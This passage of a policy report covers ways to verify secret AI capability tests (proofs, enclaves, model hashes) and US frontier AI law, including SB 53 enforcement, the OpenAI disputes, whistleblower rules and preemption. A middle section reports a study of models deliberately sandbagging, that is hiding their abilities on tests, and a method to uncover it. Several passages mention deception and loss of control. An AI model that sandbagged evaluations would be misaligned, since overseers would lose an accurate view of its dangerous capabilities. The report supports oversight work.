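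| Size of a proof | 18.8 megabytes | About 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No; about 20,000 proofs would reveal them |

The figure for FlashProve's overhead comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One token is enough for a multiple-choice test if the model answers with a single letter. At 1,024 tokens per question, FlashProve could prove all 240 of the institute's answers in about 37 minutes on one chip. But current models do much better when they can reason at length before answering, and a 1,024-token limit leaves little room for that. FlashProve is far from able to prove a cyber range run, which can use tens of millions of tokens.

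A more basic difficulty for the biology test is that a zero-knowledge proof hides only the model from the institute. The company still has to see the questions, because it produces the proof by running its own model on them. If the questions must stay secret, the institute still needs an enclave. Proofs suit tests whose questions are already public or that the evaluator is willing to retire afterwards.

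Both systems also prove the computations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary models use rounded decimals and can give slightly different results on different machines. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. That is probably close enough when a model scores far from the threshold on a danger test, but not when it scores just below it.

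In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove a model's computation as companies run it, by checking random samples of that computation after each reply. Sampling gives a looser guarantee, because at the default settings a company could skip almost half the work in any part of the computation and still pass. So far the prototype has worked only on small models, and proving a reply from one with 0.6 billion parameters took about seven and a half minutes.

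### Is the tested model the one in use?

A company could pass the institute's test with one model and sell another. Song lists several substitutions that save money and are hard for customers to detect from the model's text alone, including a smaller model, heavier compression of the same model and a lower limit on reasoning.

A hash of a model's weights can link a published test score to the model that customers use. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposed that a company publish its test score with a proof that contains this hash. The company would later attach a proof with the same hash to a reply to a customer, which would show that the score and the reply came from the same model.

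Proving a reply takes 40 to 95 times as much computing as an ordinary reply, so proving every reply would be impractical, but spot checks are feasible. The company would log a hash of each reply as it sent it, and the institute would later pick 300 at random and ask for proofs. The institute would then have about a 95% chance of catching a substitution that affected 1% of replies. At 80 times the normal computing, 300 proofs take as much as 24,000 ordinary replies, a small amount for a service that sends millions a day. The company would, however, have to serve its customers the whole-number version of the model, because otherwise the proofs would cover a different model from the one customers used.

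Enclaves can do the same job without the heavy computing. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave that serves customers looks up the audited model's hash in the public log and loads only a model that matches it. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the reply to the model and its test score. Anthropic has described a related system for running its models on trusted servers, in which a "keyserver" controls which machines may decrypt data. Anthropic is exploring versions in which outside parties would check the code and run their own keyservers.

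Matching hashes is difficult in tests of dangerous capabilities because these tests need a version of the model without refusal training, which has different weights and therefore a different hash from the version on sale. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also changes its hash. Schnabl and colleagues address this by compressing the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the small model came from the large one. A company could record its refusal training in the same way, so that the institute tests the model before that training and customers get the model after it. Nobody seems to have tried this on a frontier model, and training one inside enclaves would take far more sealed hardware than testing it.

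The same weights can also behave very differently depending on the settings and tools they run with. A model allowed to reason for an hour and use a web browser is more dangerous than the same model with a ten-second limit and no tools. The signed statement should therefore cover the settings and tools as well as the weights. None of these checks would reveal a stronger model that only the company's own staff use, since no customer receives replies from it.

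### What a true score leaves open

A chip can sign a test result even if the test is bad. Outsiders can't judge the questions because they are secret, but the institute can make a partial check possible by hashing each question separately, with a different random number for each. An independent biologist can later read 20 questions chosen at random and confirm that they belonged to the real test. The biologist might find, for example, that half of them only tested recall of textbook facts.

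Sealing the test also makes weak elicitation harder to notice, because nobody reads the answers. In Schnabl and colleagues' trial, the model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, or 57.4% excluding answers that the marking program couldn't read. If the enclave had released only the first number, nobody would have known that about one answer in ten had failed because of its format. The invented result above therefore also gives the number of refusals and unreadable answers.

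Those counts wouldn't reveal whether a model deliberately gave wrong answers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers tried to recover the full performance of models that were hiding their abilities. Changing the prompts didn't work reliably, but training the models on a single correct demonstration of the task did. The training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't hiding anything, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was hiding its abilities. The institute could ask to do this training inside the enclave and publish the scores from before and after. Example Labs would have to agree to this in the first step and approve more code.

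The score also leaves out the company's misuse filters, which are usually separate programs that run alongside the model. The institute could test them with a second secret set of prompts, but only if Example Labs put the filters in the enclave too, and the company could still loosen them a week later. If the company served customers from enclaves, the signed software hash could include the filters, and a reply produced without them would carry a different hash. Comparing hashes automatically could have caught Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats on the first day, if those chats ran in the same system and somebody had set up the comparison.

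## Penalties, whistleblowers and legal limits

Suppose a journalist discovers that Example Labs skipped a test it had promised in its framework, or sold customers a different model from the one it tested. Under the state laws, only the state's attorney general can ask a court to fine the company, so what happens next depends mostly on the attorney general.

### What the laws punish

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four grounds for a fine, and the New York State Senate text has the same four. The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that:

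- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework;
- fails to follow its own framework.

Both laws make an exception for false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, but not for a company's failure to follow its own framework. Suppose Example Labs promises in its framework to run misuse filters on every chat, and states publicly that it does. An engineer has misread a dashboard, and the filters have been off for one group of users. If the mistake was reasonable, the exception covers the false statement but not the failure to run the filters.

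The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so neither law sets a fine for a smaller developer that hides an incident or lies about catastrophic risk.

### Fines measured in minutes

A company with $10 billion in quarterly sales takes in about $76,000 a minute. The last column of the table shows how long that company would take to bring in enough sales to equal each maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Equivalent in sales |
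|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

New York also charges $1,000 a day if a large developer fails to file a statement of its owners and contacts, an amount this company would make in sales in less than a second. Illinois requires a yearly audit, which is one more duty a company could violate.

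Fines this small are unlikely to change a decision about releasing a model. If delaying a model by one week cost the company 2% of that week's sales, it would lose about $15 million, 15 times California's maximum fine. The fine matters more to a company that barely qualifies as large, with sales of $500 million a year, because $1 million is about 17 hours of its sales.

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which neither law specifies. If a company releases a model without a promised safeguard and leaves it on sale for 60 days, that could be one violation or 60. New York's legislature set a daily penalty for the missing statement but not for the four main grounds, which suggests that it meant a continuing violation of those to count once. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over internal documents, and both might worry the company more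 than the fine.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would make penalties grow with global revenue and repeated violations, but it doesn't give a rate. At 0.1% of annual revenue, for example, the company with $10 billion a quarter would pay $40 million, and one with $500 million a year would pay $500,000, half of California's current maximum. The proposal lists fines for failing to test, publish a framework or report incidents, and for misrepresenting compliance. It doesn't list one for breaking the framework itself so, read literally, it might not penalize a company that broke its framework and admitted doing so.

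### The first public test of SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Nolan (2026) describes both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cyber capability, the first time it had done so for any model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

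OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified this in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the documents ambiguous.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI probably broke its framework, because it argued that the safeguards were unnecessary, not that it had applied them. If OpenAI's reading is right, whether it broke the framework depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model had not shown this autonomy in substitute tests and that internal experts agreed, but also that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already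 led public benchmarks for working alone.

OpenAI treated uncertainty about cyber capability differently from uncertainty about autonomy. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High cyber level, but treated it as High to be cautious. The company had no definitive evidence about autonomy either, but concluded that the model fell short. Its framework may have allowed this. Even on OpenAI's own reading, though, a company that said "we cannot rule it out" about both would have had to apply the safeguards.

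OpenAI could have rewritten the sentence before the release, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time if it publishes and justifies the change. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

The dispute has no known official outcome. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In September it subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

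### A second complaint, over missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet its legal duties. In it, the company promised to assign each new model to one of three risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to its evaluations under the Preparedness Framework.

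This accusation is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a card states a tier. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it broke its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it probably broke the separate duty to publish a summary of its results. OpenAI's best defense is that a summary need not name a tier and that its other evaluations covered the same risks. This defense is reasonably strong for cyber-attacks, which the cards discuss at length. It is weak for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, according to the Midas Project.

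Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million in California, but could have cost $7 million under New York's law had it been in force.

OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If a dispute like the one in February arose now, the company could argue that the promise was not binding because it was in the voluntary document.

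### Why strict enforcement could produce weaker promises

When a company writes the safety framework it must follow, it can later dispute what the framework means. Courts often read an unclear contract against the side that drafted it, which would favor the state, but they often read an unclear penalty in favor of the person facing it, which would favor the company. A safety framework is neither a contract nor a statute, so it is unclear which approach a court would take. An attorney general who sued over one ambiguous sentence would therefore risk losing the first case under the law.

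Successful lawsuits over broken promises might also lead companies to promise less. Suppose Example Labs makes 20 specific promises and independently has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. Its chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If its lawyers cut the list to five, the chance falls to 23%. The company would be much less likely to face a lawsuit, but it would be no safer, and readers would know less about its precautions.

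A minimum list of specific commitments would help more than lenient enforcement, because companies could not then avoid penalties by promising less. Promises that nobody enforces are worth little more than the voluntary ones that companies kept unevenly before 2025. A law could also reduce the fine for a company that reports its own breach and repairs it quickly, and require companies to clarify vague wording before a release. New York is better placed to do some of this, because its new office can make rules and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Officials who read a framework in advance could ask what a "High" rating triggers before any model reached that level.

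### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

The attorney general can't sue over a broken promise that nobody outside the company knows about. Employees are often the first to know, which is why Bommasani and colleagues wanted the law to protect whistleblowers.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to keep them silent. The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. These rules also cover dangers from models too small to count as frontier models.

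Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it. Their directors and officers must see the reports every quarter, except any report that accuses them personally.

If a covered employee sues, they only have to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that the employee can win only court orders and legal fees. But SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so an employee who also qualifies under California's older whistleblower law could seek more.

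*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The invented cases below show where the limits are.

| Who reports | What they report, and to whom | Protected by SB 53's own rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity tester | A catastrophic danger, to the attorney general | Yes |
| Biosecurity tester | The same danger, to a newspaper | No |
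| Sales engineer | A test that the framework promised and the company skipped, to the attorney general | No, but the older law should apply |
| Sales engineer | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law, to the attorney general | No, and the older law probably doesn't apply either |
| Contractor who reviews the model's activity logs | A catastrophic danger, to the attorney general | No |

The criticism is strongest in the case of a sales engineer who sees a danger that breaks no law. The older law protects all employees, but mainly when they report violations, and SB 53 makes very few dangerous acts illegal. A company that promised little in its framework could run a badly monitored model without violating anything. Leaving out contractors is also a serious omission, because AI companies use them for a good deal of work on their models.

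SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports also omits the state's emergency office, which collects incident reports. That office is the more obvious place to report a danger, but an employee who went there instead of to the attorney general might lose the new protection.

New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so workers there rely on the state's general labor law. That law covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports of violations and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. It may protect the sales engineer and the contractor better than California's special rules. Anthropic's proposal would protect employees and contractors who report in good faith to the regulator, federal authorities or "other appropriate recipients".

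### The federal inquiry into safety claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law, so it can act on misleading safety claims without an AI statute. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

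The FTC's power over deceptive practices is in some ways broader than SB 53's ban on false statements. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone, so good faith is not a complete defense, and it can examine voluntary policies and advertisements as well as legally required documents. But it has to show that a claim was likely to mislead customers about something important to them. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for violating an order issued after one. And if a company never claimed to have tested for loss of control, the FTC would struggle to challenge its silence as deceptive. The state laws' publication requirements fill that gap.

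### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

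Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California would help a developer challenge SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a rule that made online businesses write assessments of how their services might expose children to harmful content. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly makes it define catastrophic danger and give an opinion on how dangerous its product is, while experts disagree about whether such dangers are real.

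The state can reasonably reply that both rulings involved laws that pushed companies to take positions on other people's lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, cyber-attacks and models that escape control. The law also lets each company choose its thresholds, reach its own conclusion and redact its secrets. A statement that a model succeeded in nine of 12 runs is also clearly factual.

The risk to the law therefore varies by provision. Test results and incident reports look fairly safe, because they describe events. The general assessment of catastrophic risk is more open to challenge because it requires judgment, and a law that required companies to measure political persuasion would be even more so. If a court struck down one provision of SB 53, the others would remain in force, because the legislature made them severable.

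Investors have raised a different constitutional objection. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that bills like California's and New York's burden companies across the country far more than they benefit local residents. The Constitution limits such burdens, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Having to publish documents seems a lighter burden than having to rebuild farms, particularly since the largest developers already publish most of these documents.

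### Replacing the state laws with a federal one

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws, and SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but the administration can sue, or it can pressure state legislators, as it did in Utah over a Republican bill on transparency and whistleblowers. The White House called that bill "unfixable", according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026).

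Supporters of preemption mainly object to the cost of following many different laws. Representative Erin Houchin warns that a patchwork of fifty state laws would help China overtake the United States (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework must replace state laws to do any good (*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, 2026).

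The state laws differ little for now, and a company can meet every state's incident deadline by meeting the shortest one. The argument that they form a patchwork would be stronger if ten states copied Illinois but each required its own auditor, because a company would then pay for ten audits of the same records.

OpenAI wants Congress to put the provisions of the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Lehane, in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls the first step "reverse federalism", in which states create a common framework that becomes a national standard.

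Anthropic thinks Congress should preempt state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own proposal, and only on the specific subjects those rules cover, such as catastrophic-risk testing. Injured people could still sue under state law, and following the federal rules would not protect a company from those suits.

The choice between these plans depends partly on how often the rules will need to change. New York rewrote its act about three months after its governor signed it, and California was considering stronger rules within a year of SB 53 taking effect. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, companies would have one clear rule, but only Congress could fix the law's narrow definition of an incident. A federal minimum that states could exceed would let them fix it too, but would create some duplication.

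Politics may delay either plan. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that many members of the incoming Congress want strict AI rules, but that the president prefers light ones and could veto a bill. Londono hopes this will produce a modest compromise. It could equally produce no federal law, since overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, and the state laws would then stay in force.

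### Is disclosure enough?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The history of AI testing supports this. If a 2025 law had required models to stay below a certain score on a knowledge quiz or an early cyber range, the test would have been obsolete within a year, but a duty to publish current tests would still produce useful information.

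Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also calls SB 53 a good first step but thinks it would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal law. It says that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their promises, no minimum standard applies to those promises, no agency can update the rules, and no official can respond to an emergency. A company that found a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would not have to reduce it unless its own framework required it.

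The group contrasted SB 53 with the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, which barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The rewritten act has no such ban, so it now has the same weakness as SB 53. Illinois's audits address the lack of checking but not the lack of a minimum standard.

The missing power to update the rules matters much more for a federal law than for a California one. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a mistake in the next session, while Congress may take years even when most members agree. A law can therefore be a reasonable first step for a state but a poor permanent rule for the country. Ziosi and co-authors write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026)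 reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has called it a mistake that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack.

Anthropic's position has moved furthest. In July 2025 it proposed a law based on disclosure. In its June 2026 proposal, it wrote that transparency alone is "not sufficient" and that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Under one option, a government agency could act if:

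- the company had not completed and published its required reports and evaluations;
- the independent evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the company's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards on.

The agency could then fine the company, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, with temporary orders available in emergencies. They could also forbid it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

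This last limit would stop officials from blocking a model because they disliked the company or its politics. It would also make the evaluator's wording decisive, since the agency could seek to stop a product worth billions of dollars if the evaluator called the risk "significant", but could do nothing on that ground if the evaluator called it "low, with serious doubts about the evidence". Companies would have a strong reason to press for the milder phrase and to be less candid in their own reports. A law that gave an agency this power would therefore need evaluators whom the company did not choose, and a definition of "significant" that both sides accepted before testing began.
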